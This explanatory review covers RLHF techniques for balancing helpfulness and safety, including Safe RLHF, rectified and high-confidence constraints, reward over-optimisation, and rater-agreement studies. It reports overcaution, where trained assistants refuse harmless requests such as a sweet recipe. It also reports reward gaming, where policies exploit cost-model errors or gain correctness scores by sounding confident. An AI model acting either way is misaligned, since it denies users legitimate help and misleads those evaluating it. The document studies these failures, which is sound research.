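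To test the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, Meta kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and raised the safety data from none to about 100,000. The average safety score rose considerably and the average helpfulness score stayed level, as measured by Meta's own reward models. These averages did not reveal that the assistant refused more harmless requests as the safety data grew. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

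Meta combined helpfulness and safety when comparing its assistant with rivals, though it judged them separately elsewhere. It asked people which answer was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest", so a single judgement covered all three qualities.

### What one reward model loses when it learns both aims

Llama 2's designers assumed that a single reward model would perform worse if it had to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this with the 54 small reward models described earlier. Some were specialists in helpfulness or harmlessness, and others were trained on both. Their main measure, behavioural retention, is the share of the specialists' correct judgements that the mixed model also gets right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests, but it was much higher for simple judgements, such as recognising a clearly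 better answer to an ordinary instruction (93%) or preferring a response that refuses an offensive request (87%).

Plain accuracy shows how much these averages overstate the damage from mixing. On helpfulness tests, the mixed models averaged about 50% and the helpfulness specialists about 51%, so mixing made almost no difference. On harmlessness tests, the mixed models averaged about 61% and the harmlessness specialists about 71%.

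Even that ten-point loss needs qualification, because one of the tests, XSTest, contains both dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

| Reward model | Right when refusal is better | Right when answering is better |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Trained on helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Trained on both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

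The harmlessness model scores a refusal higher for almost any request, and the helpfulness model almost always scores an answer higher. Only the mixed model has learned much about when each is appropriate. Used together, the two specialised models could do better than the mixed one, with 98.7% on the dangerous requests and 91.4% on the innocent ones, but only if something else reliably told the two kinds of request apart. Llama 2 used prompt tags for this. With separate reward models, the hardest judgement, whether a request is dangerous, is left to the rule that chooses between them.

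On some other safety tests, the mixed model was right less than half the time. When mixed models were right, they also left a smaller gap between the scores of the better and worse answers, which gives a policy less to learn from.

The harmlessness specialists' lead on misleading answers in several helpfulness tests doesn't fit a simple trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to answers that are only superficially helpful. A less favorable explanation is that it trains the model to give low scores to anything that looks helpful. The same specialists were right only 18% of the time on an easy test of ordinary instructions, where the answer that looks better is better. A model with this bias would do well on misleading answers without detecting what is wrong with them. Under either explanation,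 a helpfulness score trained on these comparisons is seriously prone to favoring wrong answers that look good.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked inside the models for the source of the conflict. They identified the neurons (individual computing units) that were most active on each type of data, then ablated them by setting their output to zero. Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness specialist scored 12 points lower on harmlessness tests and slightly higher on helpfulness tests. Without its helpfulness neurons, the helpfulness specialist scored 7 points lower on helpfulness tests and about 5 points higher on harmlessness tests.

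The two specialists' sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets drawn from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either unshared group, which is too small a difference in size to explain the much larger drop in scores.

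The two aims can share neurons without conflict if both use them in the same way. To check whether they do, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these neurons from each specialist into the mixed model, a technique called patching. They scored each test +1 if the two patches moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, which is good evidence that the two aims compete for the same neurons on those tests. The average on helpfulness tests was −0.04, which shows little sign of a consistent conflict.

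This study used only small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, all trained on one dataset. Within SmolLM2, the mixed model's deficit on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons shrank from about 6 points at 135 million parameters to about 1 point at 1.7 billion, consistent with what Bai and colleagues found in 2022. GPT-2 showed no such trend. The study did not train an assistant on the reward models' scores, so it doesn't show how much the deficit would affect users.

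## Safe RLHF: maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

Llama 2's designers had to set a threshold and tag risky prompts in advance to decide which of two scores to use. In the same year, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University published *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method that adjusts the balance between the scores during training. It aims to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. Much of the later work on such limits for chat models tries to fix the method's weaknesses.

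### Labels, rankings and two models

Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as violence, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any category. One category includes lying, cheating and other non-violent unethical behaviour, so the label covers more than physical or legal harm. The crowdworkers then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and ranked them separately for harmlessness and helpfulness, where helpfulness meant clarity, relevance and quality.

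In Dai and colleagues' example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A well-organised answer that complies ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers did not readily separate the two questions, so the researchers wrote a guide for each stage. They tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' own answers. Raters agreed somewhat more when they judged the two questions separately than when they answered a single overall question.

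The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry formula. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, which gives each answer a cost C that rises with harm. It is an ethics score turned upside down. For a pair in which answer 1 is the more harmful, the loss is

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁ × C₁) − log σ(s₂ × C₂),

where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term teaches the model to rank the answers. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it.

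Suppose answer 1 is unsafe with a cost of 2, and answer 2 is safe with a cost of −1. The loss is 0.05 for the ranking plus 0.13 and 0.31 for the two safety labels, or 0.49 in total. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged, but the safe answer now has a cost of 1, so the loss rises to 1.38. The labels therefore fix the zero point, which comparisons alone leave arbitrary. Without a meaningful zero, a limit on the cost would have no clear meaning.

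The rankings matter too. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the output of an ordinary safety classifier, training improved harmlessness much less.

### A limit enforced by a moving weight

Ideally, training would maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

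maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where R is the helpfulness reward, E is the average over prompts and answers, and d is a safety margin. With d = 3, the average cost has to be −3 or lower.

The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for problems with constraints, turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. If J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost plus d, the problem becomes

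min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ × J_C(θ),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and λ is the weight, known as the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two steps. It adjusts the policy to raise R − λC, and then adjusts λ according to whether the policy meets the limit.

A simplified rule for the second step adds the step size times J_C to λ and keeps λ at or above zero. With a step size of 0.5 and no margin, a mean cost of +0.4 raises λ from 1 to 1.2. If the mean cost then falls to −0.2, λ falls to 1.1. The weight on harm therefore rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

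A small change in λ can alter which answer training favours. An answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1 is worth 2 when λ is 1, so it beats an answer with a reward of 1.9 and a cost of 0. When λ is 1.2, the first answer is worth 1.8, which is less than the second.

The actual update rule changes the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive, and uses a moving average of recent costs. It also divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ, so that putting more weight on harm does not simply make every update larger.

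At each step of training, Safe RLHF optimises a weighted sum of helpfulness and harm scores. The developer sets a limit on harm, and the weight is adjusted during training to meet it. Once the policy is within the limit, the weight on harm falls. This addresses the over-optimisation for harmlessness that Bai and colleagues had encountered.

### Three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model from 2023, and ran the process three times. In each round, they generated three to six answers per prompt, collected new judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest version of the model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

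Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. On the Elo scale, which turns pairwise comparisons into ratings, human judges put the final model 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Under the standard Elo formula, these leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4's judgements gave leads of 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

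The gains are large, but the test prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and the researchers' own attacks, so the improvement in helpfulness may not carry over fully to ordinary work.

The researchers also trained models with the fixed formula R − νC, using seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare the results. Values of 5 and above improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and values of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Values of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the improvements were smaller than with Safe RLHF. In another comparison, the researchers replaced the two rankings with one overall preference. This made the model notably more helpful, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

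*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the constrained problem reduces to finding one value of λ, assuming that some policy stays strictly under the limit and that training penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point, as most RLHF does. An ideal optimiser given that value as a fixed weight would find the same policy as one that adjusts the weight during training, so the comparison with fixed weights does not show that a moving weight can reach results that no fixed weight can. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which is about ranking all policies. In practice, Safe RLHF has the advantage of searching for the weight automatically, whereas a grid that jumps from 2 to 5 can miss it.

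Chittepu and colleagues use their result to avoid retraining the model. Their method generates several answers and picks the one with the highest R − λC. It finds λ by binary search on a small set of calibration prompts, which works because the average cost never rises as λ increases. The method still limits only the average cost, and it depends on the calibration prompts resembling those users will send. If a developer uses the same score to steer the model word by word, the limit is no longer guaranteed.

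### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the main weakness of an average limit "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets a limit of zero, although one answer is harmful. A model that gives two harmless answers at −1 each has an average of −1, so it counts as less safe by this measure. This makes little moral sense, because an extremely cautious answer to one user does nothing for someone harmed by another answer.

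Peng and colleagues showed the effect by further training a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average limit did not make the model safer, because it already met that limit.

Their remedy is a rectified penalty, which counts the cost of an answer only when it is above zero:

maximise E[R − λ × max(C, 0)].

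The answers at −10 and +5 now get an average penalty of 2.5λ, and the two answers at −1 get none. In practice, if the cost model scores an answer as safe, the method trains only on that answer's helpfulness score. For all other answers, it trains on both scores. Every harmful answer raises the weight λ, up to a cap, and nothing lowers it.

Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to requiring a cost of zero or less for every answer. The proof lets λ grow without bound, but the cap prevents this. The proof also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. The trained models give fewer unsafe answers than those trained with Safe RLHF, but still give some.

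| Starting model | Training method | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified penalty | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified penalty | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The average helpfulness reward rose slightly with the rectified penalty and fell with Safe RLHF. GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence on safety than the cost model's column, because the rectified method was trained against that same cost model. GPT-4 also judged a largely different set of prompts, so the gap between the columns may reflect the difference in prompts as well as the cost model's errors.

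Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a formula that looks similar but does something different:

maximise J_R − λ × max(J_C, 0), with λ fixed.

Here the penalty depends on the average cost, not on the cost of each answer. The answers at −10 and +5 would bring no penalty, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not enforce safety for each answer. However, they also use a different cost model, a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1. Because no score can be negative, a safe answer can offset only a limited amount of harm. If the limit is 0.1, nine answers at 0 can make up for one at 1, but not for two.

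The fixed penalty guarantees a bound on how far the best policy can exceed the limit. Exceeding it by v incurs a penalty of λv, and the reward gained cannot be greater than the full range of possible rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 10, setting λ to 100 keeps the excess at or below 0.1. The theorem as printed also allows negative rewards, down to −10 in this example, which would double the range and require a λ of 200. In the experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial rather than setting it from the largest possible reward, so the guarantee does not clearly apply to their trained models.

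On 1,172 prompts, people found this method's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. They found it more helpful in 602 and less helpful in 503. Since the method changed both the penalty and the cost model, these results don't show which change helped.

### Statistical guarantees and limits on the worst answers

A policy can also meet the limit on its training prompts and break it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by holding back some prompts for a final safety test. They train the policy under a stricter limit than the one it has to meet, to improve its chances of passing. On the test prompts, they then compute an upper bound on the average cost:

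upper bound = m + t × s / √n,

where m is the average cost of the answers, s is their standard deviation, n is the number of test prompts, and t is a factor that depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model.

Suppose the limit is zero, the costs average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5, and the developer wants 90% confidence. With 4,000 test prompts, the bound is about −0.1 and the model passes. With 400, it is about +0.12 and the method reports that it has found no solution.

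At this setting, the method is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit. The guarantee assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for thousands of prompts, and that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. The second assumption is much less safe, because people who want harmful answers will look for wordings that get past the model's defences. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, so a model can pass the test even if some of its answers are seriously harmful.

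In 30 trials at 90% confidence, the high-confidence method never returned a model that broke the limit. But every candidate passed the safety test, so these trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In single runs at each of five limits, the method met all five, including the two strictest, which Safe RLHF broke.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, go back to the problem of averages. They sort the costs of a model's answers from lowest to highest and compare them, percentile by percentile, with those of the starting model. The method requires

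Σ w(q) × max(Q_start(q) − Q_new(q), 0) ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost at percentile q, w(q) is the weight of that percentile, the weights add up to 1, and κ is the required improvement. The developer can put most or all of the weight on the most harmful answers.

If no percentile gets worse, this guarantees that the weighted average cost falls by at least κ. But the formula counts only improvements, so it does not prevent some percentiles from getting worse. Suppose the starting model's two answers cost −1 and +5, and the new model's cost −25 and +8. With equal weights, the formula gives an improvement of 12, which satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the harmful answer has become worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that deteriorations typically shrink toward zero by the end of training. Putting all the weight on the worst answers also stops improvements to safe ones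 from counting.

Seven versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model were trained, each with a different set of weights on its answers. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 88% to 97% for the seven versions. Five did better than Safe RLHF and two did worse. The version that scored 97% put all its weight on the worst answers. Its worst answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's but its average cost was higher, which is the trade-off such weights are meant to make. On hostile prompts from another benchmark, the version with the largest lead over Safe RLHF won 30% of comparisons, lost 21% and tied the rest. The version with equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF.

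### Every limit depends on the cost model

All these guarantees apply to the cost that a trained model assigns to an answer, not the harm the answer does. If the cost model fails to detect a kind of harm, a policy can meet the strictest limit and still cause it. Training also encourages the policy to exploit such errors. In Safe RLHF's first round, the cost model correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe. In the next two rounds, after the researchers added harder prompts, new cost models classified about 85% correctly.

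Another weakness of the high-confidence method is that its cost model learned only from rankings, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. So even if the bound on the average cost is statistically sound, a limit of zero does not reliably separate safe answers from harmful ones.

Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The answer says that this isn't possible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith, yet the cost model rated it unsafe. In a larger test, experts checked 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. The cost model marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86 of those. The new classifier, trained on 2,500 labelled examples, marked 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. A policy trained with a cost model that wrongly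 flags so many safe answers would learn to avoid certain words and refuse harmless requests.

The size of the difference is doubtful. In Peng and colleagues' study, a public version of Safe RLHF's cost model classified 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers as safe. Differences in the prompts or in how the scores were interpreted probably explain part of the discrepancy.

Pandit and colleagues also argue that the rankings outweigh the safety labels. Six answers to a prompt have only six labels but form 15 pairs, and each pair pushes up the more harmful answer's cost, even when both answers are safe. This argument is weaker than the keyword tests because the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both labels in every pair, so the labels gain influence along with the rankings.

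*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) presents algorithms that don't require a fitted cost model. During training, people compare the policy's behaviour for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge whether individual examples are harmful. The paper proves that the policy converges toward the best one that meets the limit. The proof assumes that the number of possible situations and actions is finite, that some policy stays below the limit by a margin, and that the researchers know exactly how differences in harm affect people's choices. The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate model of the raters instead of an accurate cost model, and the limit again applies to an average.

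### When more of a score makes answers worse

Safe RLHF limits harm but sets no upper limit on the helpfulness score, so training can still over-optimise that score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured this problem for a single reward model. They used a fixed "gold" model instead of costly human labels, and trained an ordinary reward model on the gold model's judgements. When they trained a policy on the ordinary model's score, the gold score eventually began to fall.

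In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a reward combines several scores. They trained GPT-2 to predict the next line in everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As the standard of true quality, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety.

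Training on either score alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. The paper calls the score value at which quality starts to fall the proxy point. Fitting a surface to the data gave the pair of score values at which quality was highest, and these differed from the two proxy points found separately.

The likely reason is that the scores are correlated. If training on one score also raises the other, a developer cannot set a safe value for each in isolation. Suppose adding warnings to an answer raises both its politeness score and its harmlessness score. A few warnings may improve the answer, but a policy trained on both scores is rewarded twice for each one. It may therefore add too many before either score reaches the level at which optimising it alone would make answers worse. A fixed weighted sum handles this poorly because the scores stop being useful at different times, and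 stopping training early can suit only one of them.

Moskovitz and colleagues therefore use the joint proxy points as targets. One version of their method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each score's average to equal its target. Each score has its own multiplier. If a score is below its target, its multiplier is positive and training raises the score. If a score is above its target, its multiplier can become negative, and training then lowers the score. Safe RLHF's multiplier never goes below zero, so training can stop rewarding caution but can't penalise a model for being too cautious.

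Another version only requires each score to reach its target. Once a score reaches it, its weight can drop to zero. This simplifies training, but optimising the other scores can then push that score past its target.

Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping each score within its useful range improved text quality. The evidence comes from one small model and automatic measures. Both scores measure reply quality, so the results don't show how well the method would work with an ethics score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single reward model built from a language model, again using a gold model to find the proxy point.

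Finding these points requires a trusted measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues found them by comparing several training runs, or by checking quality periodically during a single run and adjusting the targets. For an ethics score, the trusted measure would probably have to be careful human judgement, which is expensive and can be wrong. The 2022 version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that labels can differ from what people want, such as when raters choose an answer that only appears to meet their aims. A target based on such labels would hold the policy at the wrong point.

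## How far raters agree on correctness and on moral acceptability

Ethics scores and most task scores begin with human judgements, even when a trained model later does the scoring. If two careful people label the same answers differently, a model trained on their labels learns a mixture of two standards. Developers therefore often give some answers to several raters and measure how far they agree.

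### Why raw agreement misleads

The share of matching labels depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 answers safe, and they agree on 84. If they had handed out the same labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because both would say "safe" 81% of the time and "unsafe" 1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieve:

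κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In this case it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each rater had called half the answers safe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68.

The low kappa points to a real problem, because each rater flagged ten answers as unsafe but they agreed on only two. A model can learn little from these labels about what unsafe answers look like, however often the raters agreed that ordinary answers were fine.

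Some researchers still consider it a defect that kappa can be so low when raters nearly always agree. For this reason *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the raters call safe. In the first example this is 0.18, so AC1 is about 0.80, a good score, although kappa for the same ratings is poor. *Llama 2* reports AC1 and AC2, the version for graded scales, for human evaluations with three raters per comparison, on the grounds that they were the most stable measure. But when a set contains few unsafe answers, a high AC1 is weak evidence that raters can recognise them.

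### Facts are not always easier to agree on

Two studies measured rater agreement on both safety and helpfulness, and their results conflict. Together they do not consistently support the natural expectation that people disagree more about morals than about facts or usefulness.

Dai and colleagues report in Safe RLHF that crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. If the crowdworkers chose between two answers without ties and picked each position equally often, these figures correspond to modest kappas of about 0.38 and 0.33.

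Sadhu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024), in *ATHENA*, had three people judge a language model that carried out tasks with simulated tools, such as a car's cruise control. The average kappa between raters was 0.76 for safety and 0.44 for helpfulness. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on helpfulness to the lack of a shared definition. An automatic judge had rated 86% of the runs safe and 48% helpful. Lopsided labels tend to lower kappa, so the imbalance in the safety ratings does not explain the higher agreement on safety. There were only 30 test cases, though, so one different choice can change kappa considerably. If two raters each flag four of 30 runs, kappa is 1 when they flag the same four and 0.71 when they share three.

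Other studies measured agreement on only one of the two, and several found considerable disagreement about correctness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowdworkers check model-written text for ten kinds of error. AC1 was highest for refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot, and lowest for factual errors (0.64), which take work to check. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), raters who had passed a qualification test looked for factual errors in summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.53 for whether a summary contained any error, but only 0.19 for intrinsic errors, which misstate the source.

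The lowest figure for safety comes from *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), which reports an average inter-rater reliability of 0.25 for ratings of how harmful AI-generated images were. But the researchers had deliberately picked disputed images. All five experts had agreed that an image was unsafe for 44% of the source collection, but for only 5.5% of the sample. The 0.25 therefore probably understates agreement on ordinary images.

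| Study | What people judged | Statistic | Correctness or helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Chat answers | Raw agreement | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Agents using tools | Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Hosking and colleagues | Factual errors in texts | AC1 | 0.64 | Not reported |
| *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* | Factual errors in summaries | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | Not measured |
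| Rastogi and colleagues | Disputed images | Inter-rater reliability | Not measured | 0.25 |

Raters do not always disagree more about morality than about correctness, though the rows cannot be ranked against each other because they use different statistics and materials. Agreement seems to depend at least as much on how specific the question is and how much work it takes to answer as on whether it is a moral question. Whether an agent paid a bill without permission is a moral question with a fairly clear answer, while a rater asked "How helpful was it?" must decide what counts as help. Raters can also agree more on a soft quality such as empathy than on a seemingly technical one such as fluency. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median agreement between experts was 0.53 on empathy and 0.28 on fluency.

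Dai and colleagues also tested a single overall question, and agreement fell to 61.7%. Weighing helpfulness against safety gives raters one more thing to disagree about. With separate questions, raters don't have to make this trade-off. The disagreement about it remains, and the developer settles it by choosing a weight or a limit.

The researchers' spot checks gave a similar result. They approved at least 90% of the raters' work when raters gave separate labels, but less than 80% when raters answered the single question. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers accepted batches of separate labels only if they reached 90% approval.

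### Why raters disagree

Vague instructions are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of chat answers on five qualities, each on a five-point scale. Agreement was poor at first, so they clarified the guidelines, for example on whether an answer has to be coherent with earlier turns of the conversation. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a four-point gap between two raters counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

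| Quality | First collection | After improvements | After final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Clearer guidelines only partly explain the rise. When the first three raters were more than two points apart on helpfulness, Wang and colleagues recruited two more and kept the three ratings that agreed most. If five people rate an answer 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, the dataset keeps only 3, 3 and 4, which hides the wide split. The team also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and finally dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart. In all, about half of the annotations never reached the dataset. The final 0.79 measures agreement among the ratings that were kept, so it is weak evidence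 of how far people agree on correctness.

Raters can also lack the knowledge a question requires. Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts with computer code because their raters were not programmers. Missing expertise can lower agreement if raters guess, but it can also raise agreement if they overlook the same mistakes, so a high kappa on correctness doesn't prove that the ratings are right. Hosking and colleagues checked a sample themselves and found that crowdworkers reported too few factual errors.

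To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues showed them some answers that the model had written for a different prompt. The raters scored the misplaced answer lower than the answer it was paired with over 97% of the time, so inattention probably explains little of their disagreement about facts.

Raters can still disagree because their values differ, even when they understand the instructions, know the subject and pay attention. For example, one rater may consider a stereotyped picture harmful while another finds it merely unoriginal. Training raters further can make their labels more similar, but partly by replacing their views with those of whoever wrote the guidelines.

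In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a successor to the Safe RLHF data, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) showed annotators GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning before they decided. Agreement ranged from 82.3% between crowdworkers and GPT-4 to 88.2% between the project manager and the researchers. These are raw percentages for raters who had seen the same suggestions. The project also sent back batches in which its checkers disputed too many labels, and annotators set aside questions that were highly subjective or beyond their knowledge. The figures mostly show that the project applied one standard consistently. They are much weaker evidence that people would reach the same verdicts independently.

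### Who disagrees

Some of the disagreement is between social groups. *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo and colleagues, introduced safety ratings from a large and deliberately varied group of people because earlier work had neglected such differences. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part of the dataset has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The 173 raters were balanced by gender and between the United States and India, and each question received an average of about 72 answers.

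Collecting many ratings of the same answer can reveal disagreement that a small panel would miss. If 40% of people find an answer unsafe, the majority of a random panel of three will call it unsafe 35% of the time, so the label depends largely on who is on the panel. With 72 raters, the margin of error for the 40% is about 11 percentage points.

For the overall rating in DICES, raters judge whether a reply is unsafe for any reason, including misinformation, so they can rate a reply "unsafe" for a factual error that involves no moral fault. The dataset also has separate ratings for harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024).

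Rastogi and colleagues applied the same approach to about 1,000 images. They recruited 630 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each image received about 32 ratings from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe), first for harm to the rater and then for harm to others.

| Group | Average harm to the rater | Average harm to others |
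|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |

Age alone made almost no difference. The gaps by gender and ethnicity were statistically reliable when raters judged harm to themselves, but they were smaller when raters judged harm to others. The gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.43 points to 0.20, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Some of the apparent disagreement about harm may therefore be a difference in whom the images affect.

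Group membership also predicts an individual's rating poorly. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, and that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Raters in narrower groups sometimes agreed with each other more. Black raters from Generation Z agreed with each other 1.38 times as much as they agreed with outsiders, compared with 1.12 times for Black raters as a whole.

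Rastogi and colleagues report that in 25% of cases, the wider group judged images unsafe that most trained experts considered safe. The gap was largest for bias, but experts were often stricter about violence. In the DICES conversations, experts rated more replies unsafe overall than the crowd did, so neither group is consistently more cautious.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, asked whether a higher score from a group of raters reliably means a more severe violation. For each score, they computed the share of items that are unsafe by a reference standard. If that share is 40% at both a score of 1 and a score of 3, the higher score adds no information about severity by that standard. A second measure captures how well the group separates unsafe items from the rest, by the same standard.

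The results depended on whose judgement was used as the standard. When Mishra and colleagues used the experts' labels for the same images, scores from Latinx and East Asian groups tracked severity least closely, though these groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others did. When they used all the other raters' judgements, Black groups ranked lowest on both measures. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, scores from religious groups and LGBTQ+ groups tracked the crowd's view of severity less closely.

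These results suggest that a developer who controls quality by removing raters who often disagree with the rest, as Wang and colleagues did for helpfulness, could remove a minority's considered view of harm along with the careless work. Mishra and colleagues say that their measures are not meant for excluding groups.

### Whether one judgement colours the other

Separate questions help only if raters judge each quality separately. In a halo effect, a rater's impression of one quality affects their rating of another. Hosking and colleagues' study gives some evidence of this. Raters reported more factual errors and contradictions in answers shown with the wrong prompt, even though the prompt does not change whether a text is true or contradicts itself. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people decide early that an answer is bad and then expect to find errors in it. Some raters may instead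 have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong as an answer to this question", although the instructions told them to judge the facts alone.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either cautiously or with authority, hid these instructions from the raters, and compared the crowdworkers' error reports with their own. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers reported more. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. A model trained on such ratings can raise its correctness score by sounding confident.

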